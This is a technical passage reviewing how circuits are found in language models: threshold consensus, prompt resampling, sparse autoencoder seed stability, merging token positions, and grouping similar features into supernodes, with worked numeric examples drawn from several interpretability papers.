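| S | 0.75 | 0.97 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| T | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

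When the settings are nested, every edge in the tightest graph is also in the two looser ones, so the consensus is always the same as the tightest graph. Here, both contain only P.

With crossed settings, the three graphs are {P, Q}, {P, Q, R, S} and {P, R}. The consensus is again P, but it no longer equals any of the graphs, because each of the two tight settings removes an edge that the other keeps.

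Crossing the thresholds helps less than this suggests. The consensus is the graph that a single run at (0.6, 0.90) would produce, which combines the tightest node threshold with the tightest edge threshold. The example assumes that edge scores stay fixed, but the algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues recomputes them after removing nodes. An edge can therefore pass the edge threshold at one node threshold and fail it at another, and only such edges can make a crossed consensus differ from the graph produced by the tightest combination.

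### What the overlap figures measure

Parekh tested the method on 50 factual prompts with Gemma-2-2B and 20 with Llama-3.2-1B. Differently pruned graphs of the same prompt had a mean Jaccard index (the number of edges in both graphs divided by the number in either) of 0.33 on Gemma and 0.35 on Llama. The consensus was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the graphs. The ICML abstract gives a factor of 28, with 86% of the influence retained.

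Two graphs can have an overlap of only 0.33 without contradicting each other. This happens, for example, when one graph contains the other and has three times as many edges.

One run in *CIRCUS* shows how much the choice of thresholds can matter. Across three settings, 25,478 edges survived at least once and 625 survived every time (the consensus). Leaving out the setting with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.95 raised the consensus to 6,917 edges, while leaving out either of the others changed nothing. The paper reports pairwise overlaps from 0.025 to 0.27 for this run, with a mean of 0.13. Three nested graphs with 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges would have overlaps of 0.02, 0.09 and 0.27, with the same mean. The graphs were evidently nested and differed only in how far they were pruned, so the reduction by a factor of 40 is the size of the loosest graph divided by that of the tightest.

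Survival frequency depends on which settings a researcher tries. For the same run, the paper also gives results for a slightly different set of three and for a grid of 25:

| Settings | Core edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| Original three | 625 | 0.78 |
| Alternative three | 887 | 0.79 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 180 | 0.72 |

Hundreds of edges change from core to contingent or back even when the model and prompt stay the same. A survival frequency of 1 is therefore meaningful only alongside the list of settings used.

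### Whether the consensus keeps the edges that matter

"Influence retained" is the sum of edge weights in the circuit divided by the sum in the full graph. Computing it involves no intervention on the model, so it doesn't test whether an edge has a causal effect. According to the ICML abstract, a low value provably indicates an unfaithful circuit. The score is therefore useful as a warning, but a high value doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

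The consensus of 625 edges retained 0.78 of the influence, compared with 0.73 for the 625 edges ranked highest by influence. This is weak evidence for the value of consensus. When a score is a sum, the best set of a given size is the one with the largest terms, so the influence ranking can score lower only because it sorts by a quantity other than the terms being summed.

Ranking edges by survival frequency as well as influence also helps little, because an edge usually survives many thresholds by having a high score. When Parekh multiplied influence by survival frequency instead of using influence alone, the influence retained rose from 0.63 to 0.64 at 200 edges and from 0.67 to 0.71 at 400. It was unchanged at 625 edges and slightly lower at 2,500.

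The causal evidence comes from activation patching on 20 prompts. Parekh corrupted the residual stream at randomly chosen combinations of layer and token, restored the original values at the consensus nodes' positions, and measured how much the score of the correct next token recovered. The mean recovery was 19.4, against 6.8 for random positions and 1.6 for nodes matched by influence. One version of the paper gives the highest possible recovery as 34.2 and another gives 22.2, so the consensus nodes achieved either 57% or 87% of it.

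This test restores whole activation vectors, so it tests locations in the model and can't confirm particular features or edges. The matched nodes also did worse than random ones, which is odd because they should have done better if influence predicts importance. They may have been a poor control for some other reason. When Parekh instead corrupted the prompts with activations from another prompt, the recoveries were 7.3, 3.5 and 0.4. The consensus beat random places on only 12 of 20 prompts and matched nodes on 13, which could easily happen by chance.

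The best single setting for each prompt, picked after seeing the results, beat the consensus on 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts. Researchers can't identify that setting in advance, so the consensus is still a cautious default when they have no reason to prefer one setting, though it will usually be worse than a well-chosen one.

The core also leaves out more than half of the influence in the union. When Parekh added up influence edge by edge, the 625 core edges accounted for 47% of the total. Another 6,214 influential edges, which survived only one or two settings, accounted for 45%. A reader who looks only at the core could miss alternative routes to the same output.

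### Drawing a new sample of prompts

Every setting in *CIRCUS* starts from the same measured effects, so the method can't detect errors in those effects. Resampling the prompts instead tests whether an edge's average effect depends on a few particular examples.

Suppose an edge has an average effect of 0.101, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts, and the threshold is 0.1. In samples of 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.005, so the edge will fall below the threshold about 42% of the time. An edge with an average effect of 0.12 and the same standard deviation would almost never fall below the threshold. Resampling the prompts therefore mostly affects edges near the threshold, and there can be many of these.

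Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits of attention heads and MLPs vary when the prompts are resampled, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement, and the circuits found had a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Part of the variation comes from the model itself, because in GPT-2 even effects computed exactly typically had a standard deviation of about half their mean across inputs. When the effects were approximated with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

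Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is at least 0.8 under this kind of resampling. Their circuits came closer to this figure with newly generated datasets (0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80). The averages aren't strictly comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement.

That omission matters because agreement circuits can change a lot with wording. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found circuits for single sentences in GPT-2 Small and compared them across sentence templates. The circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Drawing more prompts from one template would make the circuit look more stable without revealing the other group.

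Wu and colleagues also show that a better scoring formula, called conductance, can reduce the instability. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient of the output measure by the activation's total change. Conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change during that step, then adds the results. Suppose the input changes from one prompt to the other in two equal steps, and an activation goes from 0 to 3 and then to 4. If the gradient is 0.1 during the first step and 0.5 during the second, the activation's contribution is 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.8. Conductance gives this value, while integrated gradients gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

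Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits found with conductance overlapped with each other at least as much as those found with integrated gradients, and often more. Some published instability is therefore measurement error. This error doesn't affect the node scores of Marks and colleagues, who interpolate the activation itself in equal steps.

For circuits made of SAE features, *CircuitSteer* (2026) provides a small test on Gemma-2-2B. Its researchers used the circuits to build steering vectors, which they add to the model's activations to reduce an unwanted behaviour. They drew two independent samples of contrasting examples for each behaviour:

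| Quantity | Toxic text | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of edges (Jaccard) | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Overlap of nodes (Jaccard) | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Similarity of steering vectors (cosine) | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The reduction in each behaviour was also similar for both samples. The sycophancy circuits had fewer edges in common but gave more similar vectors, because each vector averages the directions of many features. A stable effect on behaviour is therefore poor evidence that individual edges in a diagram are stable.

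Researchers can also use resampling to choose a circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a circuit-finding method on many random subsets of the data and keep only components that behave consistently. This guarantees that the circuit won't change under a limited number of edits to the dataset. They report circuits with up to 80% fewer components and up to 56% higher accuracy. The guarantee covers only edits to the data, so a different dictionary could still lead to a different circuit.

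### Retraining the dictionary

A feature that reappears when researchers retrain the dictionary from a different random seed is less likely to be an accident of one training run. But in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. A circuit built from one of these SAEs could contain many features that have no counterpart in another.

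*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 96 smaller SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the model's next-word predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Pruning by effect may therefore favour stable features, although this experiment did not involve circuits.

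A feature that fails to reappear may still be meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features together covered much the same part of the activation space in each run. Two SAEs can describe the same plane using different directions, so their individual nodes differ but together represent the same thing.

A feature that reappears across seeds may still be a poor unit of explanation. For transcoders trained on Gemma 3 4B with two different seeds, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that, in most configurations, more than half of the shared features were close copies of single neurons. Different transcoders can be expected to find the same neuron because it is a fixed part of the model, but that neuron may still respond to several unrelated concepts.

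A threshold inside the SAE explains some of the disagreement between dictionaries. Li trained SAEs on Pythia-70M from six seeds, each keeping only the 32 strongest features at a token. Li then rebuilt one SAE's graph from a second SAE's graph by writing each of the first SAE's features as a combination of the second's. This reproduced 85% of the graph on the features active in the first SAE, measured by squared edge weights. The figure fell to 47% when the second SAE could contribute only its own active features.

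Most of the loss came from features that fell just below the SAE's activation cutoff. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, whereas adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. The SAE had therefore excluded relevant features before pruning, so changing the pruning threshold could not bring them back.

### Varying several choices at once

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices together, including the threshold, the type of ablation, the evaluation metric and the sample of prompts. GPT-2 Small's task was to name the recipient, and the circuits' components were attention heads and MLPs. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

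Circuit size also accounts for part of this. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and about 18% of all pairs match a circuit of the smallest size with one of the largest. Such a pair can overlap by at most 0.1%, even if the large circuit contains all of the small one.

Mahale also converted each circuit into a short statement about which layers did most of the work and how many components were involved. The most common statement, for 41% of circuits, was that many components were involved, mainly in early layers. The next, for 28%, was that few were involved, mainly in late layers. The probability that two circuits gave different statements depended on what Mahale held fixed:

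| Held fixed | Probability of different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| Threshold | 71% |
| Evaluation metric | 59% |
| Circuit size | 27% |

Fixing the threshold barely reduced the disagreement between circuits. It also would not have made them similar in size, because the threshold accounted for only about 4% of the variation in size, while the combination of ablation type and contrasting inputs accounted for 79%. Comparing circuits of equal size removed most of the disagreement, and the discovered circuits were then more consistent than random ones, which differed 42% of the time. Researchers comparing circuits across studies should therefore match the circuits' sizes before comparing their edges.

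Some of the remaining disagreement could reflect real redundancy in the model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under assumptions that include approximate linearity, that a task can have several equally faithful circuits with little overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. But interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples, and Mahale's mostly did not. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, hardly more than expected by chance given their accuracies.

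## Merging one feature's appearances at different tokens

A feature that is active on five tokens can count as five nodes or as one. The choice affects which features pass a threshold and determines whether the graph shows where in the text each feature is active. Marks and colleagues choose according to the type of prompt.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" keeps token positions separate for templated prompts. Its sentences for testing agreement across a relative clause all follow the pattern "The athlete that the managers like", so the second token is always the subject and the sixth is always the clause's verb. If a plural-noun feature appears at both the second and fifth tokens, it is treated as two nodes with separate effects.

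In free text, such as a biography, token 12 might be a name in one text and a comma in the next, so an average effect at token 12 would mean nothing. Marks and colleagues therefore add up a feature's effects at all the tokens of a text, then average the totals over texts. This is position collapsing, and it means that each feature appears in the circuit only once. If $IE_{i,t}(x)$ is the effect of feature *i* at token *t* of text *x*, the scores for a dataset *D* are

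$$\text{templated: } \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x} IE_{i,t}(x) \qquad\qquad \text{free text: } \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x}\sum_{t} IE_{i,t}(x)$$

The templated treatment requires tokens to line up across sentences. If the model's tokenizer splits a noun into two tokens, every later token in that sentence shifts by one position, and the averages mix tokens with different roles.

Adding a feature's effects across tokens, as in the free-text treatment, makes sense if the feature does much the same job wherever it is active. This approach suits the biography classifier, whose input is the average of the activation vectors at all tokens, so no position has a special role. It is less natural for next-word prediction, which the model makes at the last token. Marks and colleagues still used it for circuits that continue number sequences or predict "to", because those examples came from ordinary text.

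The same threshold also applies to different quantities under the two treatments. Marks and colleagues used a node threshold of 0.1 both for agreement across a relative clause, where it applies to an effect at one token, and for the biographies, where it applies to a total over the whole text.

### How summing removes some features and adds others

Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and feature A has an effect of +0.30 at one token and −0.28 at another. A appears twice in the graph when positions are kept separate, but merging sums its effects to 0.02, so the merged graph omits A. Feature B has an effect of 0.02 at each of twelve tokens. Each effect is below the threshold, but they sum to 0.24, so B appears in the merged graph.

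A researcher could also add up absolute values or take the largest one. The table includes a third feature, C, whose small effects point in both directions:

| Feature | Effects | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 and −0.28 | 0.02, removed | 0.58, kept | 0.30, kept |
| B | +0.02 at twelve tokens | 0.24, kept | 0.24, kept | 0.02, removed |
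| C | +0.02 at six tokens, −0.02 at six | 0, removed | 0.24, kept | 0.02, removed |

The signed sum estimates the effect of changing a feature at every token at once, assuming the effects at individual tokens add. This makes it the right measure for SHIFT, which sets features to zero throughout the text. Setting A to zero everywhere would barely change the output, but someone who wants to know how the model works would probably still want to see A, because it has a large effect at two tokens.

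Summing absolute values prevents effects at different tokens from cancelling, but it also accumulates noise. Suppose a feature has no real effect, and its estimated effect at each of 100 tokens is off by 0.01, with a random sign. The absolute values add up to 1.0, ten times the threshold, while the signed sum would typically be around 0.1.

Taking a feature's largest absolute value across tokens keeps the same features as thresholding each position separately and then merging. But it misses features like B, whose many small effects may add up to something important.

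Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much these choices matter for edges between attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small, on the task of naming the recipient. They ranked the edges by the sum of absolute scores over all tokens and prompts. They then made two other rankings, one using the signed sum within each prompt and one using the largest absolute score in each prompt. The table gives the share of top-ranked edges that changed:

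| Edges compared | Signed sum instead | Largest value instead | Same rule, different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 17.5% | 3.6–3.9% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 14.6% | 2.1–2.4% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 12.4% | 2.2–2.3% |

About one in six of the most important edges therefore depends on the rule for combining positions, a far larger share than changes with different prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that, across five models, signed summing over five token positions kept 87–93% of the total absolute score, so 7–13% cancelled. The two results are compatible because a modest total loss can push many edges out of the top ranks if it falls mainly on a small share of all edges.

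Neither result shows how much a feature's effects cancel across tokens. A head produces output at every token, so its effects at different tokens can often oppose each other, but a feature that is active on only one token has no other effect to cancel with.

### What a merged graph no longer shows

In the circuit that Marks and colleagues found for agreement across a relative clause, features at the subject detect whether it is singular or plural. Other features, at the next token, detect the relative pronoun "that". At the last token of the clause, "like", attention brings in the subject's number, and features there promote the matching verb form. The graph shows where the model detects the subject's number, where it uses it, and which edges carry it between tokens.

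Merging would keep an edge from a plural-noun feature to a plural-verb feature but would not show that it spans four tokens. In the simple agreement task, with inputs such as "The parents", the noun is the last token, so the same edge stays within one token. Both edges would look the same in the merged graphs. An attention feature on the path would suggest that information had moved between tokens, but attention can also read from the current token.

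Merging can also hide which noun the model used. The word "managers" is plural too, and a model that took the number from the nearest noun would be doing the task wrong. This is a minor problem with the contrasting inputs that Marks and colleagues use, because only the subject differs between them. With zero-ablation, however, a plural-noun feature would have an effect at each noun where it is active, and merging would add those effects together, so a reader couldn't tell whether the model used the subject or the nearest noun.

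*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes how one attention head in layer 13 of a larger model, Pythia-1B, carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. The prompts follow a fixed pattern with a prepositional phrase and contain the word "the" twice. The researchers intervened on the attention from one source token at a time to the final token and found that none of the relevant heads drew on either "the", so they could leave both positions out of the circuit. A merged graph could not show this, because it includes a neuron either at every token or at none.

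Merging can even create paths that don't exist. Suppose feature *q* is active at tokens 1 and 5. At token 1, it receives an input of 3 from feature *p*, but it has no route to the output from there. At token 5, it receives an input of 1 from feature *r* and supplies everything the output receives. The influence of each source on the output is:

| Source | Positions separate | Positions merged |
|---|---|---|
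| *p* | 0 | 0.75 |
| *r* | 1 | 0.25 |

In the merged graph, *q* has one set of inputs and one set of outputs, so *p* seems to reach the output through *q*. Pruning by influence would then favour *p*, which has no effect on the output, over *r*, which accounts for the whole result.

Merging makes some comparisons easier. Marks and colleagues found that the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases share over 85% of their features. Their prepositional phrase example, "The secretaries near the cars", is one word shorter than their relative clause example, so comparing features at particular tokens would require a rule for matching positions. Comparing lists of features does not require one.

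### Grouping tokens by their role

Merging a feature's appearances only across tokens that play the same role keeps some information about position. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) does this for Gemma-1 2B, on prompts that contain several pairs of words joined by arrows, a pattern the model has to continue. The researchers sort tokens into six types: the initial instruction, inputs, arrows, outputs, line breaks and everything else. Each combination of a feature and a token type is one node.

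If feature A from the earlier example had its +0.30 effect at an arrow and its −0.28 effect at an output word, it would stay in the graph as two nodes. If both effects were at arrows, they would still cancel. The division also let the researchers check whether parts of one task's circuit were specific to that task, by switching them off while testing another task.

Haklay and colleagues extend the idea to prompts of different lengths. They define a schema, which is a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every prompt. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", for example, "war" is the subject. In a prompt about the Black Plague, the subject span would contain both words. The method has four steps:

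1. Score every edge separately at every token, including edges that cross from one token to another.
2. Within each prompt, add up the scores of all edges that connect the same two components in the same two spans.
3. Average these totals over the prompts and build a circuit from the strongest edges.
4. To test the circuit on a prompt, turn each edge back into all the token-level edges that it represents.

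Suppose an edge from the subject span has scores of 0.05 at "Black" and 0.08 at "Plague" in one prompt, which sum to 0.13, and a score of 0.09 at "war" in the other. Its average across the two prompts is 0.11. Summing within a span can still cancel positive and negative scores, but a span usually covers far fewer tokens than a whole prompt.

Scoring edges that cross tokens takes extra work. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token so far. These comparisons determine how much weight each token gets, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the tokens' values. To score an edge, Haklay and colleagues replace one query, key or value with its version from the contrasting prompt, recompute the head's output, and multiply the change by the gradient of the output measure.

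Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens with values of 2 and 0, so its output is 1, and each unit of output adds 0.3 to the measure. Replacing the value of 2 with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the edge through the value scores −0.3. If the researcher instead replaces that token's key and its share of attention falls to a quarter, the output falls to 0.5 and the edge through the key scores −0.15. An attribution graph, which holds attention patterns fixed, could include the effect of the value but not that of the key.

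Designing a schema by hand takes knowledge of the task and the model, so Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do it. They asked Claude to write a schema for each of three samples of five prompts, and then to combine the three schemas. They accepted the combined schema if Claude could apply it to at least 80% of the sampled prompts. Claude then labelled the whole dataset, and they kept a run only if at least 90% of the prompts had valid labels, meaning that the spans were in the right order and each token belonged to exactly one span.

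In one version, they also used gradients to mark the tokens to which the studied model's output was most sensitive. One task was to complete a range of years such as "from the year 1741 to the year 17". The language model's schema had put the whole starting year in one span, but with the marks it separated "17" from "41", as the human-designed schema does. The last two digits need their own span because they determine which completions are correct.

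Haklay and colleagues evaluated the circuits by how often a circuit's top prediction matched the full model's. They tested GPT-2 Small on the year and recipient tasks, and Llama-3-8B on the recipient task and on working out whom a pronoun refers to. Circuits with separate positions or spans reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits without them, and on the year task they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness. Schemas made with the marks did about as well as human-designed ones, and slightly better on the recipient task in Llama-3-8B.

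Part of this advantage comes from how the comparison counts edges. If a circuit without positions includes an edge, it has to include that edge at every token, even if the edge matters at only one. The result shows that the position-specific circuits use a smaller part of the model's computation, but not that they are easier to read, since a repeated edge would appear just once in a merged diagram.

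A schema also requires its spans to appear in the same order in every prompt. In the recipient task, the recipient's name comes first in some prompts and second in others, so Haklay and colleagues had to split the prompts into two datasets with separate schemas. A single schema would have to put both names in the same span, which would mix up the names the model has to tell apart.

The nodes in these experiments were embeddings, attention heads, MLPs and output scores, and recording positions would probably help less with features. A head operates at every token, so a circuit without positions keeps it running in many places where it isn't needed. A feature is already inactive at most tokens, and its description often implies its position. For example, a feature for relative pronouns is active on "that" whether or not the graph records the position.

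Features would also make the graphs much larger. Pythia-70M has about 1,860 active features per token, so a schema with nine spans would start with roughly 17,000 feature nodes or more. Merging all positions divides the number of feature nodes by at most the number of tokens, and it removes none if every feature is active on only one token.

### Merging thousands of image positions

The case for merging is stronger in image generation. The model that Mazur and colleagues studied represents an image as 1,024 patches and its text prompt as 512 tokens, and each of their graphs explains the input to one feature at one position. They merge all appearances of a source feature *i* by adding its signed contributions to the target over positions *p*:

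$$\bar{A}_{i \to \text{target}} = \sum_p A_{i,p \to \text{target}}$$

They then prune the merged graph by influence. The median sizes at each stage were:

| Stage | Nodes, image features | Nodes, text features | Edges, image features | Edges, text features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before merging | 10,356 | 4,092 | 1,442,714 | 1,302,581 |
| After merging | 900 | 1,010 | 272,805 | 421,750 |
| After pruning | 310 | 493 | 16,297 | 61,240 |

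Merging reduced the graphs for image features by a factor of more than 11. Mazur and colleagues explain that most of the reduction comes from combining error nodes and input nodes, rather than copies of the same feature. Their limit of 1,000 backward passes allows at most 1,000 feature nodes in a graph, so more than 9,000 of the 10,356 nodes must be errors or inputs. The merged graph has one input node for the image, one for the text, and one error node of each type per layer and stream.

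These merged error nodes are even harder to interpret than ordinary ones, since each can combine failures at hundreds of unrelated patches. Error nodes also supplied a large share of the target's input in the pruned graphs for image features, an average of 30%, excluding a constant term.

Mazur and colleagues store a map of each feature's activation at every position to keep track of where it is active. For example, with the prompt "A red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph for a feature that represents red in the image contained three features for "left" and none of the three for "right". When the researchers swapped the objects, the graph contained the features for "right" instead. The maps show that the features are active on the phrase for the red object and its location, which explains why the graph includes that object's location.

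The maps don't show cancellation. Mazur and colleagues warn that a feature's merged edge can be small because its contributions at different positions have opposite signs. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 at two patches and contributes +0.30 at one and −0.28 at the other. Its map shows two equally bright spots, but its merged edge has a weight of only 0.02. Storing the contribution at each position as well as the activation would reveal the opposite signs. Mazur and colleagues don't think cancellation was the main limitation in the graphs they analysed.

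As a precaution, they merge positions only after they have finished searching for nodes. If they merged first, a feature whose contributions cancel across positions might never enter the graph. However, the search drops a feature's contribution at each position where it is smaller than 0.001. A feature that contributed 0.0008 at each of 1,000 patches would lose a total of 0.8 before the sum was taken.

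Graphs for image features lose more in this way. Before merging, the contributions in these graphs differed from the target's actual input by a median of 6.5%, compared with 4.2% for text features. Mazur and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of positions each merged edge combines, which is about five for image features and three for text features, so more small contributions can fall below the cut-off.

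### Averaging activations instead of summing effects

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, merge tokens before estimating connections. They average each SAE feature's activation over all the tokens of a sentence, which leaves one number per feature for each sentence. They then fit a sparse linear regression that predicts the averages in one layer from those in the previous layer, and treat the non-zero coefficients as edges. They applied this method, CircuitLasso, to GPT-2 Small with 8,551 sentences and 32,768 features per layer.

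A feature's average activation measures how active it is across tokens, while its summed effect measures what it does to the output. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 at two tokens of a ten-token sentence and is inactive at the rest. Each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the output measure at one token and subtracts 0.1 at the other. Its effects, +0.4 and −0.4, sum to zero, but its average activation is 0.8. Adding ten tokens on which the feature is inactive would halve the average to 0.4 without changing the summed effect.

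Averaging also removes token order. A language model can pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, but a regression on averages can link a feature at the end of a sentence to one at the beginning. Yin and colleagues found an edge from a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". They consider it spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. Averaging makes such edges more likely because it can link features even when the model passes no information between the tokens where they are active.

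Even so, their circuits for judging whether a sentence is grammatical were about as faithful as circuits from the intervention-based method of Marks and colleagues. Grammar depends on word order, which the averages discard, but features in later layers can respond to the order of earlier words. The set of active features therefore probably retains some information about word order, even without their positions.

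## Grouping similar features into one node

Pruning removes unimportant features, but many of those that remain play similar roles. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", Ameisen and colleagues found three features active on "Digital", which respond to the word in different cases and contexts. On this prompt, all that matters about the word is that it starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. A reader would learn little from following each one separately, so they are drawn as a single box, called a supernode.

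Position collapsing merges occurrences of the same feature at different tokens, so a program can do it without interpreting the feature. A supernode combines different features, sometimes at different tokens, so someone has to judge whether their roles are similar enough to group.

Near-duplicates can also distort pruning. Suppose six features share a role and each has an influence of 0.05, for a total of 0.30. An unrelated feature with an influence of 0.10 ranks above each of them, so a strict threshold can keep it and remove all six. Grouping before pruning would avoid this, but someone would have to label thousands of features.

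### Why near-duplicates occur

One cause of similar features is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Each candidate was active on only some of the prompts, and features seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. A smaller dictionary might reduce the problem, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

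*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that SAEs split some binary properties into many small features with no clear interpretation when studied on the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 Small. A dictionary may also need several features with overlapping ranges to represent a continuous quantity, such as the size of a number.

Other near-duplicates come from repetition across layers. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) describes "pass-through" features, which correlate strongly with a feature in a neighbouring layer and have a similar meaning. In many models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying older information to keep it from becoming too weak relative to newer information. With a separate transcoder per layer, each round of amplification can add another feature to the graph, as in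 the long path of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder shortens such paths but can still split a concept into several features within a layer.

What a group means depends on why its features are similar. If the dictionary has split one unit into several features, grouping them restores that unit. If the features really differ, as the three "Digital" features do, the group is valid only where the difference doesn't matter. A different subset of the features may be active on another prompt, which makes it hard to check whether a mechanism generalizes.

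### The edge between two groups

Ameisen and colleagues compute the edge from a source group *S* to a target group *T* as

$$\text{edge}(S \to T) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} x_i \sum_{j \in S} A'_{i,j}}{\sum_{i \in T} x_i}$$

*A*′ seems to contain edge weights scaled so that each node's inputs sum to 1, and the external fraction *x*ᵢ seems to be the share of node *i*'s input that comes from outside its group. The formula adds up the input each target feature receives from the source group, then averages these sums over the target features, giving more weight to features with more outside input.

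Suppose the source group contains two "Digital" features, D₁ and D₂, and the target group contains two "say D" features, T₁ and T₂. All the edges are positive, and T₂ gets most of its input from T₁:

| Target feature | From D₁ | From D₂ | From T₁ | From other nodes | External fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 0.40 | 0.20 | – | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| T₂ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

T₁ receives 0.60 from the source group and T₂ receives 0.15, so the edge is

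$$\frac{1.00 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.15}{1.00 + 0.25} = 0.51$$

A plain average would give 0.375, which would understate the source group's role because T₂ mostly passes on what T₁ has already received. The weighting only partly corrects this, giving an edge of 0.51 even though both target features get 60% of their outside input from the "Digital" features. Of the remaining 0.49, other nodes account for 0.34 and the connection inside the target group for 0.15.

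The formula sums over source features but averages over target features, so a group with more features tends to have stronger outgoing edges. A thick arrow in a diagram may therefore mean either that a few features have strong connections or that many have weak ones.

### Group size and intervention strength

The same issue arises when researchers intervene on a group. In the acronym graph, features for each word promote features for saying its first letter in the right place, and these lead to the completion "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues test a group by multiplying the activation of every feature in it by −1. The "say D" group has six features, while "say A", for an A in second place, has only one. Multiplying the "say A" activation by −1 had only a minor effect on the score for "DAG", but multiplying it by −5 had a larger one.

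Suppose, for illustration, that each feature adds 0.5 to the score. Multiplying its activation by −1 turns +0.5 into −0.5, a change of 1.0:

| Group | Features | Strength | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "say D" | 6 | −1 | −6.0 |
| "say A" | 1 | −1 | −1.0 |
| "say A" | 1 | −5 | −3.0 |

If the "say D" group were split into two groups of three features, each would have half the effect of the original, even though the model hasn't changed. Intervening on two groups with equal strength therefore doesn't show which role matters more unless the groups are comparable.

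Group size is only part of the explanation in the real graph, because the strength of individual edges also varies and "say A" affects the output indirectly, through a group for "say DA". For each group, the researchers chose the range of layers in which suppression had the largest effect on the output, so their tests are better evidence that a group can have the predicted effect than of how large its effect normally is.

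### How much depends on judgement

Ameisen and colleagues call grouping "inherently somewhat subjective". Depending on the claim they want to illustrate, they group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar edges. They prefer to group features that promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one group contains features for "Michael", for Michael Jordan and for other celebrities, as well as a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. The researchers tried clustering features by their output directions and by their edges, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

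A grouping chosen to illustrate a claim can't also be independent evidence for it. Intervening on the group helps, but it tests only the combined effect of its features. Suppressing the "say D" group, for example, would give the same result whether one feature caused the whole effect or all six contributed.

Features that look alike can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features that both generally respond to the word "green". They lie in similar layers, promote similar words and are active on similar texts, so grouping by description would probably put them in one node. When a prompt asks for the color of grass, both are active on the same token, but suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature connects mainly to features for hexadecimal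 color codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the prompt asked for the hex value of green.

The researchers then collected ten sets of three to five similar-looking features, with only one in each set that changed the model's answer when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5:

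| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

There are only ten of these sets, and they are deliberately difficult. Still, the information people most often use to label features gave results barely better than guessing. Connections helped more, which is a reason to check a group's edges as well as its descriptions.

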